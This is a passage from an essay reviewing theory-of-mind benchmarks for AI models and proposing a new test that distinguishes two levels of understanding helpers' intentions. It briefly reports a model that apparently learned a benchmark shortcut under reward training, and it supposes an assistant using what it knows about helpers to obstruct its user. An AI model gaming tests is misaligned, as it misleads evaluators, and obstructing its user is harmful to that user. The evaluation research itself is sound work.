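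The network's results on two belief tasks were more lopsided. When an agent had seen an object move to another room, the network predicted that the agent would search the new room 97.5% of the time. When the agent had missed the move, the network was right only 2.4% of the time, because it predicted that the agent would go to the object's real location. An observer who assumed that everyone knew the facts would answer the same way. But Li and colleagues note that the network may just not have learned that a wall can block an agent's view.

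In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed people and models animations of two simple shapes pushing objects around a walled space. The people and models judged which of 36 possible goals each shape had, and whether the two shapes were friendly, neutral or adversarial. People were right about 89% of the relations and 78% of the goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model, was less accurate than people, and like the other comparison models it did much worse on goals than on relations. Some of that gap is probably because there were 36 goals to choose from and only three relations.

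The relations only partly match second-order goals. Ying and colleagues label two shapes friendly if they share a goal, such as moving a ball to the same corner, but shapes can share a goal without either caring what the other wants. Some of the adversarial pairs are only competing for the same ball. The clearest second-order goals are in the "opposing" scenes, where one shape tries to stop the other from reaching its goal.

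Models also have trouble with the cues people use in real scenes. In November 2026, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues published *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, a benchmark about young children's gaze, gestures and physical contact. Current vision-language models recognised the context of a scene well but had substantial gaps in identifying people's actions and interactions. A model that can't tell where somebody is looking will struggle to distinguish an informed helper from an ignorant one on video, however well it reasons.

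### MuMA-ToM

MuMA-ToM comes closest to testing the two levels, because it has separate questions about beliefs, social goals and beliefs about another person's goal. It has 225 scenes and 900 multiple-choice questions, 300 of each kind. Each scene is split between video and text, so a model has to combine them. Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give about 33%.

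| | Belief about the world | Social goal | Belief about another's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| LIMP (GPT-4o and Gemini with inverse planning) | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |

Shi and colleagues found that the models, which date from 2024, often misread small or hidden objects in the videos. But poor vision was not the main problem, since GPT-4o still scored only 53.2% when given a correct list of the actions. Like a mid-level observer, the models also often failed to tell deliberate hindering from a failed attempt to help by someone with a false belief.

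Newer models do much better overall. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) gave several of them a text-only version of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 75.7% and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.8%. Some of the improvement since 2024 may come from the format, since the models didn't have to interpret video. Qian and colleagues don't break these scores down by question type, so it's unclear whether the models are still weak on social goals.

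GPT-5.4 scored 95.9% on MuMA-ToM when Qian and colleagues added a program that tracks what each person has seen and believes. Its remaining errors were largely about social goals. The program alone, with hand-written rules and no AI model, scored 93.7%, about the same as people. Qian and colleagues had adjusted the rules to the wording of the questions, though not to the answers, so a high score on the test may not require much understanding of minds.

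The design of the questions also limits what they show about the two levels. Shi and colleagues recognised that someone who gets in another person's way may be a hinderer or a misinformed helper. To give each question one clearly best answer, they state or imply some facts about that person's mind and ask about the rest. In the question about Jessica, for instance, they tell the model to assume that she knows what is in the cabinet. A mid-level observer would assume this anyway, so it could answer correctly.

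The questions about another person's goal are more demanding. In half of them, the right answer is that somebody has a false belief about what the other person wants, a case the infant experiments have not yet tested. A mid-level observer would assume that Sarah knew David wanted his book on the desk and conclude that she was hindering him, but that conclusion is not among the three options. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, classes these questions as a form of second-order belief, which matches the 2013 sense of the term.

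A model can find the right option about Sarah without considering what she has seen, because both wrong options contradict themselves. In one, she thinks the book is already where David wants it and moves it to help him. In the other, she thinks he wants it on the coffee table and puts it there to hinder him. The published scores also combine true and false beliefs about goals, although a mid-level observer would go wrong only on the false ones.

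### Beliefs in stories and conversations

Qian and colleagues also tested models on four benchmarks that have no questions about helping or hindering. The table shows how well two models did in text, without the extra program, and includes MuMA-ToM for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it mainly asks about | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where someone thinks an object is | 79.7% | 80.2% |
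| BigToM | What someone believes or does after seeing or missing a change | 86.9% | 92.0% |
| MMToM-QA | What one person at home believes and is looking for | 48.7% | 64.2% |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs, up to four layers deep | 72.1% | 74.9% |
| MuMA-ToM | Beliefs, social goals and beliefs about goals | 75.7% | 80.8% |

These totals mix different abilities. Half of the ToMi questions ask only where an object is or used to be, which doesn't require attributing a belief to anyone. In Hi-ToM, 60% of the questions have at least two layers of belief, and the others have one or none. Even with the tracking program, models made most of their Hi-ToM errors on the questions with more layers of belief.

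ToMATO separates beliefs about goals from beliefs about beliefs. Shinoda and colleagues had two copies of a language model play characters with different personalities and talk to each other. Before each remark, each copy wrote down a thought the other couldn't see, such as what its character wanted or what it thought the other character wanted. These hidden thoughts became the right answers to 5,400 multiple-choice questions. Questions where one character had misread the other went into a separate false-belief set. The table gives GPT-4o mini's scores, with people's scores in brackets. Guessing would give 25%.

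| Mental state | What a speaker has in mind | What the other speaker thinks it is | The same, when the other speaker is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 76.3 (87.5) | 65.2 (87.5) | 60.2 (84.4) |
| Intention | 80.1 (96.9) | 64.9 (93.8) | 47.4 (78.1) |
| Desire | 81.9 (93.8) | 75.7 (84.4) | 71.8 (78.1) |

The model did better on desires than on beliefs in all three columns. It was almost as good as people at recognising a mistaken belief about a desire, but much worse at recognising a mistaken belief about an intention. The human scores are rough because people answered only 32 questions per cell, so one answer changes a score by about three points. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than GPT-4o mini overall, at 77.9% against 73.5%, but a closely related Llama model had written the conversations. These results are also dated, and there appear to be no published ToMATO scores for 2026 models.

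ToMATO's questions about what one speaker thinks the other wants test second-order beliefs in the 2013 sense. But the model doesn't have to work out whether the speaker wants the other to succeed. ToMATO therefore tests the second-order beliefs that full theory of mind has and the mid level lacks, but not the second-order goals that both levels share.

### Acting on what partners know

In all of these benchmarks, a model judges other agents from the outside. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead has models control agents that work together in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might be the only one that knows which cabinet the team needs, and have to tell a partner who can reach it. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full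 information, so failures should mostly come from how agents share and use information.

After each task, the researchers also asked the agents about one another's knowledge, with questions such as "what state does agent 0 think the fridge is in?" The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed and of these questions answered correctly, for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions |
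|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the seven models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably act on it. They examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

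On the standard set, both Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering questions about them, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. All the models in the table answered more questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard set, so the hard set's questions may have been easier even though its tasks were harder. Completion rates on the hard set are low partly because a program generated its tasks mainly from examples that current models had failed. The error margins suggest that each model attempted about 40 tasks per set, and the results include no human scores. EnactToM shows that a model's performance at reporting and at acting can differ, but not that models are always better at reporting.

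EnactToM tests whether a model keeps track of what its partners know about the world, not what they know about someone's goal. In half of the tasks, all the agents receive the same goal, so a model doesn't have to work out whether a partner wants to help. In the other half, agents also have private goals, and a model may do better if it guesses its partners' goals, but the questions afterwards are only about knowledge.

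### Whether models do better on goals or beliefs

Whether models judge goals better than beliefs depends on the kind of goal. In ToMATO, models did better on desires than on beliefs, as young children do. In MuMA-ToM, the 2024 models did much better on beliefs about the world than on social goals. One likely reason is that people in a conversation often make clear what they want, while someone who is hindering another person has a reason to hide it. Some of the belief questions in MuMA-ToM are also easy. For example, if Mary tells John where the beer is and is trying to help him, she probably thinks it is there.

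First-order goals can also be hard to infer when nobody mentions them. In MMToM-QA, even with the tracking program, most of the remaining errors came from questions in which a person's path through the home did not make clear what they were looking for. These errors may reflect missing evidence more than a weakness in inferring goals.

If the mid and full levels formed a scale for machines, models should find social goals easier than beliefs about another person's goal. People did in MuMA-ToM, scoring 94% on social goals and 87% on beliefs about goals. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored slightly lower on social goals than on beliefs about goals, while Llava showed the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence against a fixed order, since the scores were not far from chance and the questions differed in other ways. Newer models score well enough to make the comparison informative, but nobody seems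 to have published their unaided scores by question type.

### The case that no test covers

The benchmarks include informed helpers and, in MuMA-ToM, helpers who are wrong about what someone wants. None appears to include a helper who doesn't know what someone wants. MuMA-ToM comes closest, but its questions always have one option that is clearly the most likely, and the options for a social goal are helping, hindering and acting independently. A model therefore can't answer that an action doesn't settle what someone intends, which is the right answer for the offstage elephants.

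## How a test of the two levels for artificial agents could be built

Adding an ignorant helper to an existing benchmark would not be enough to place a machine at either level. The puppet show had ignorant helpers, and it still couldn't tell the mid level from goal completion. A test for machines needs three comparisons, and in each of them the helpers' actions stay the same while the reasons behind them change:

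- Accident: one person helps on purpose and another helps by accident. This separates an observer who attributes second-order goals from one who only tracks goal completion.
- Ignorance: the helpers either know what the other person wants or don't. This separates the full level from the mid level.
- Mistake: the helpers are wrong about what the other person wants. This separates an observer who attributes beliefs from one who only notices whether somebody is informed.

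The test below is a new proposal that nobody has tried on a machine. The rival helpers and the ignorance comparison come from Hamlin and colleagues, and the accident comparison resembles the later infant study of deliberate and accidental helpers. The scenarios, predicted answers and trial numbers are new.

### A text scenario

In one possible test item for a language model, Lena works in a shared pottery studio that keeps red clay in one cupboard and white clay in another. For four days both cupboards were open, and Lena took red clay each day. This morning both are locked, and Lena is at her wheel with no clay. Omar unlocks the red cupboard and Ines unlocks the white one. The model has to say which of them was trying to get Lena the clay she wanted.

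One sentence about Omar and Ines changes from version to version:

- Informed: they worked at the next table on all four days.
- Ignorant: they joined the studio this morning.
- Mistaken: they joined this morning, and the owner gave them a list that wrongly puts white clay next to Lena's name.

The accident version needs a different ending. Omar and Ines have again worked beside Lena all week, but this time both of them unlock the red cupboard, on different mornings. Omar already has his clay and goes straight back to his wheel. Ines takes out the gloves she left there the night before. Lena gets her red clay both times. The story has to make Ines aware of which clay Lena uses, because a mid-level observer would assume she knew anyway. The question is which of them would have unlocked the other cupboard if Lena had been using white clay. The answer is Omar, because only his goal depended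 on Lena's.

| Version | Goal completion | Mid level | Full level, ignorance only | Full level, with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Can't tell | Omar | Omar | Omar |
| Informed | Omar | Omar | Omar | Omar |
| Ignorant | Omar | Omar | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Mistaken | Omar | Omar | Can't tell | Ines |

The test should include "can't tell" as an answer. The infants had no way to express it, so their lack of a preference could have meant several things. But a cautious model might choose it every time, so the answer should count as evidence of the full level only if the same model names Omar in the informed version. The informed version also helps identify a model that always picks the first person named in the story. If half the stories name Ines first, such a model picks Omar half the time, which would look like the full level if the test used only the ignorant version.

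The story avoids words such as "see" and "think". *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) leaves such words out of its stories because they can alert a model that somebody's knowledge matters. Its method would also produce enough stories for the test. Language models wrote 3,600 short stories set in places like shops, hospitals and offices, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human reviewers all approved on every point.

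### A robot scenario

A robot version of the test can use the office corridor. The robot watches Maria carry four boxes to the archive while the storeroom is also open. Two porters sit behind a window with a blind. Both doors then close, and Maria arrives with another box. One porter opens the archive, and the other opens the storeroom.

In the informed version the blind is up while Maria carries the four boxes, and in the ignorant version it is down. The porters are equally close and familiar in both, which removes the main weakness of the offstage elephants. In the mistaken version, the porters watch Maria take four boxes to the storeroom. Then the blind comes down and she takes the next four to the archive. A porter who wants to help would now open the storeroom. In the accident version, both porters open the archive on separate occasions, but one of them only wants to fetch his own trolley.

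The robot then chooses a porter to help Maria in another building, where both porters will know her destination, and earns a reward if her box arrives. Before choosing, it can give up a small amount of reward to watch the porters again with the blind up. A full-level robot has more reason to do this in the ignorant version than in the informed one, while a mid-level robot has equal reason in both. The full level therefore predicts an action as well as the lack of a preference.

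*Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks from research on people and animals and describes how to turn such tasks into simple grid worlds. People can play them too, for comparison. Because a machine may have no experience of glass, Michelson and colleagues suggest training some machines with transparent barriers and others without. This matters for the test with the blind, since a robot that doesn't understand windows would fail it for reasons unrelated to either level.

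The robot could also control the blind. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which a language model must act so that characters form particular beliefs. Even when the belief is true, the model must make sure the character observes the right events. Similarly, a full-level robot with a willing porter should raise the blind before Maria sets off, whereas a mid-level robot would see no need to.

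### How many trials the test needs

Suppose a machine must choose between the two helpers in the ignorant version and behaves as Hamlin and colleagues' models predict for infants. A machine at the mid level would pick the apparent helper 75% of the time, and one at the full level would do so 50% of the time. Each choice of the apparent helper then multiplies the odds in favour of the full level by 0.50/0.75, or 2/3, and each choice of the other person multiplies them by 0.50/0.25, or 2.

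A full-level machine makes both choices equally often, so a typical pair of trials multiplies the odds in favour of the full level by 4/3. Sixteen pairs multiply them by (4/3)¹⁶, which is almost exactly 100. A mid-level machine picks the apparent helper in three trials out of four, so four typical trials multiply the odds in favour of the mid level by (3/2)³ × 1/2, or about 1.69. At that rate, reaching 100 takes about 35 trials. If the evidence grows at its average rate, a Bayes factor of 100 therefore takes 32 to 35 independent trials.

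The number depends heavily on how strongly a mid-level machine prefers the apparent helper:

| Mid-level machine picks the apparent helper | Trials needed if the machine is at the full level | Trials needed if it is at the mid level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 226 | about 229 |
| 65% | about 98 | about 101 |
| 75% | about 32 | about 35 |
| 90% | about 9 | about 13 |

The mid level predicts the same preference in the informed and ignorant versions, so each machine's preference in the informed version can be the estimate, in place of the 75% from infants.

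These figures are also averages, and with 32 trials a full-level machine has only about an even chance of producing a Bayes factor of 100. About 80 trials raise the chance above 90% at either level. The arithmetic is the same for the comparison between ignorance and false belief in the mistaken version. It is also the same for the accident comparison if a goal-completion observer chooses at random and the others pick the deliberate helper 75% of the time. With four versions, the whole test would take about 320 stories.

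The trials must also be independent, which is easier to arrange with infants because each infant made only one choice. Asking a model the same question 80 times mostly measures its consistency on that question. Stories from one template are not fully independent either. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used 192 false-belief passages built from 12 templates, or 16 per template. The usual correction divides the number of passages by 1 + (16 − 1)r, where r is the correlation between answers to passages from the same template. If r is 0.2, the 192 passages provide as much information as about 48 independent ones, and if r is 0.5, only about 23. New settings therefore add more information than new names and objects in old settings.

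### Judging helpers and being one

A machine can help people without being able to recognise when others are helping. For example, an assistant built to pursue whatever its user wants has a second-order goal, but it need not attribute such a goal to anyone. It could fetch Lena's red clay every morning and be unable to tell that Omar was also trying to help her get it.

Helpful behaviour is also weak evidence about what produced it. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, give the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. An onlooker couldn't tell whether the person considered what the colleague wants or just always opens doors. Changing the colleague's destination would show whether the help depends on the colleague's goal, but not whether the helper can recognise a second-order goal in others. The test should therefore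 score the machine's judgments about third parties and leave its own helpfulness to other tests.

The difference matters in practice when an assistant works with several people. A mid-level assistant might serve Lena well but still report Ines for obstructing her, when Ines had only followed the wrong list. An assistant could also judge every helper correctly and use that knowledge to obstruct Lena.

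### Memorized stories and surface cues

Language models have probably been trained on many versions of the Sally and Anne story, so they may pass the test without theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this problem to the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red mark on its forehead sees its reflection and passes by touching the mark. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead when it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test could still be a good one for children. Hu and colleagues also warn of "training away", in which companies use new test items to update their models, so that scores rise while the underlying process stays the same.

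Keeping the stories private and writing new ones for each round would reduce the risk of memorization. Memorization is also a weaker explanation of success than it used to be. Models in 2023 often failed when familiar stories were changed slightly, but *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models handle altered tasks much better, and attributes part of the improvement to their training in step-by-step reasoning.

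Surface cues are harder to remove. Michelson and colleagues describe a honeybee experiment with a good control. Bees that had found flowers on a boat in the middle of a lake danced to indicate the place, but no other bees flew there. When the boat was near the far shore, the others did go. They may have found the first location implausible, or the dancers may just have smelled of lake water. So the researchers moved the whole hive to a field with flowers in the corresponding positions. The bees still preferred the place that matched the shore, although the dancers could no longer smell of lake water.

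Single words can change a model's answers in a text test. Rivière and colleagues found that models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a person when a passage ended with "thinks" than when it described the person going to fetch the object, even if the person had seen the object move. They also asked about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. Olmo2 13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters, was more likely to give the old location for this character if the *other* character had missed the move. The pottery test should therefore include somebody who knows which clay Lena uses, such as the owner's deputy, and check that the model doesn't treat that person as ignorant too.

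Trickier stories can make a failure harder to interpret because, as Hu and colleagues point out, adversarial items may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. A few factual questions, such as who unlocked which cupboard, would show whether a model that failed had followed the story.

### Whether a machine could pass without attributing anything

A model can also learn the pattern of a benchmark without memorizing any of its items. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* describes small models trained on 3,200 questions with at most three layers of belief. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, was trained only on the right answers, and its accuracy on questions with four layers rose from 24% to 88%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. When a somewhat larger model was trained with rewards for correct answers, its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose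 from 41% to 79%, while its written responses became 88% shorter. It had apparently learned a shortcut that fit the way a program had generated the stories.

The pottery test would be open to the same shortcut if the helpers who didn't know were always the ones who had arrived that morning, because a model could learn to answer "can't tell" whenever it read about newcomers. Some stories should therefore include newcomers who have talked to Lena about her red bowls at breakfast, and old colleagues who spent the week in another room. The helpers' knowledge would then depend on the whole story rather than on one phrase.

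Even a varied test measures only a pattern of answers, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computations that produce them, and want more tests of the computations. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define theory of mind by the problem it solves, so a machine that adapts well to others needs no explicit model of their minds. Van der Meulen and colleagues mention a program that learned a negotiation game from records of human play and did about as well as one designed to reason about its opponent's mind.

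A machine's answers are probably enough to decide whether it treats ignorant helpers fairly in familiar settings. How it computes them matters in new settings, where a shortcut may stop working. Psychologists have a similar worry about people. According to *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, Cecilia Heyes uses "submentalizing" for general processes, such as automatic shifts of attention, that can look like reasoning about minds. Passing the test would show only that a machine answers as a full-level observer would.

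### Recognising what someone knows and using it

In one SimpleToM story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy. Gu and colleagues ask whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Recent models nearly always recognise that Mary doesn't know. But most, including GPT-5, scored at least 30 points lower when predicting what she would do.

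Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an extreme case in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It was right about what people knew 99.4% of the time, about what they would do 28.9% of the time, and about whether their behaviour was reasonable 26.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The model tended to judge Mary as if she had known about the mould, as a mid-level observer judges an ignorant helper. When asked directly what she knew, it gave the full-level answer, so the same model might seem to be at different levels depending on the question.

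Some of the gap is easy to close. When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of Mary's mental state, its accuracy in predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%. Giving it worked examples raised that accuracy to 66.0%, but its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell to 14.0%. Evidently, a model that gets better at using knowledge in one task doesn't necessarily get better at using it in another. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting recognition and application separately. The pottery test should do the same, and include questions about what Omar and Ines know as well as what they were trying to do.

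An agent may predict another's action correctly but not use the prediction to choose its own. Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet scored 0.97 points per round less than perfect play. Choosing at random would score 1 point less, and a simple program that counted past moves scored only 0.08 less. These models are old, but Juneja and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 models on their hard household tasks. The robot version of the test directly measures whether an agent uses its predictions, because the robot has to choose a porter.

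The wording of a question can also prompt a model to consider other minds. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to consider other minds, and then reasoning correctly about them. They asked models how many layers of belief various benchmark questions required, and GPT-4o was almost always right. The questions had made the first step obvious. Asking "Who was trying to help?" similarly prompts a model to think about intentions. If the question were instead whom Lena should go to for help tomorrow, the model would have to work out for itself that intentions matter.

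### Whether the levels form a scale

On a true scale, a machine that passes a harder test should also pass the easier ones. A machine can pass or fail the accident, ignorance and mistake comparisons in eight combinations, and only four fit that pattern: passing none, accident alone, accident and ignorance, or all three. If machines passed each comparison at random, half of them would still fit. The two levels would therefore be a convincing scale only if nearly all of a large and varied set of machines fit one of those four combinations.

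Exceptions are likely, since engineers have already built machines that track who has missed what without attributing second-order goals, and others that do the reverse. Even if children acquire these abilities in a fixed order, designers don't have to build them in that order.

Systems that learn might still acquire these abilities in a consistent order. Rivière and colleagues tested saved copies of language models from different points in training. Olmo2 13b generally became able to report where an object was before it did well on false beliefs, as one would expect if the second ability builds on the first. But it remained poor at saying who had put the object in its original place, which it should need to know to work out whose belief was false. So even if one ability appears before another in training, that doesn't show that the later one depends on the earlier one. Running the pottery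 test on saved copies would show whether models pass the accident comparison before the ignorance comparison, and whether the order is the same across models.

The main rival measure is depth of mentalizing, the number of times one mind represents another. In Wagner and colleagues' version, an agent at depth −1 considers only its own plans, an agent at depth 0 also models its partner, and an agent at depth 1 considers what the partner believes about the agent. Depth can extend to any number of layers and suits games, where players gain by reasoning one step further than their opponents.

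However, it doesn't separate the mid level from the full level. Neither observer considers what Omar and Ines believe about the observer, so both would probably be at depth 0. Counting layers of mental states doesn't separate them either, since "Omar wants Lena to get what she wants" and "Omar knows what Lena wants" have two layers each. Shinoda and colleagues treat the number of layers and the kind of mental state as separate dimensions, and the two levels differ only in the second.

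A deeper theory of mind also doesn't always show in behaviour. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, a learner that models its teacher's belief about the rule behaves exactly like one that models only the rule, because the teacher always knows the rule. Similarly, a test can't distinguish full from mid theory of mind if the helper is informed. Whichever measure researchers use, they need a case in which somebody lacks information that the observer has.

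For machines, the results would be more informative as a profile than as a single level. The profile would score each comparison separately, and recognition separately from application. For systems that negotiate or compete, it could also include depth. A profile could also describe a robot that noticed the blind was down but couldn't tell a porter helping Maria from one fetching his trolley.
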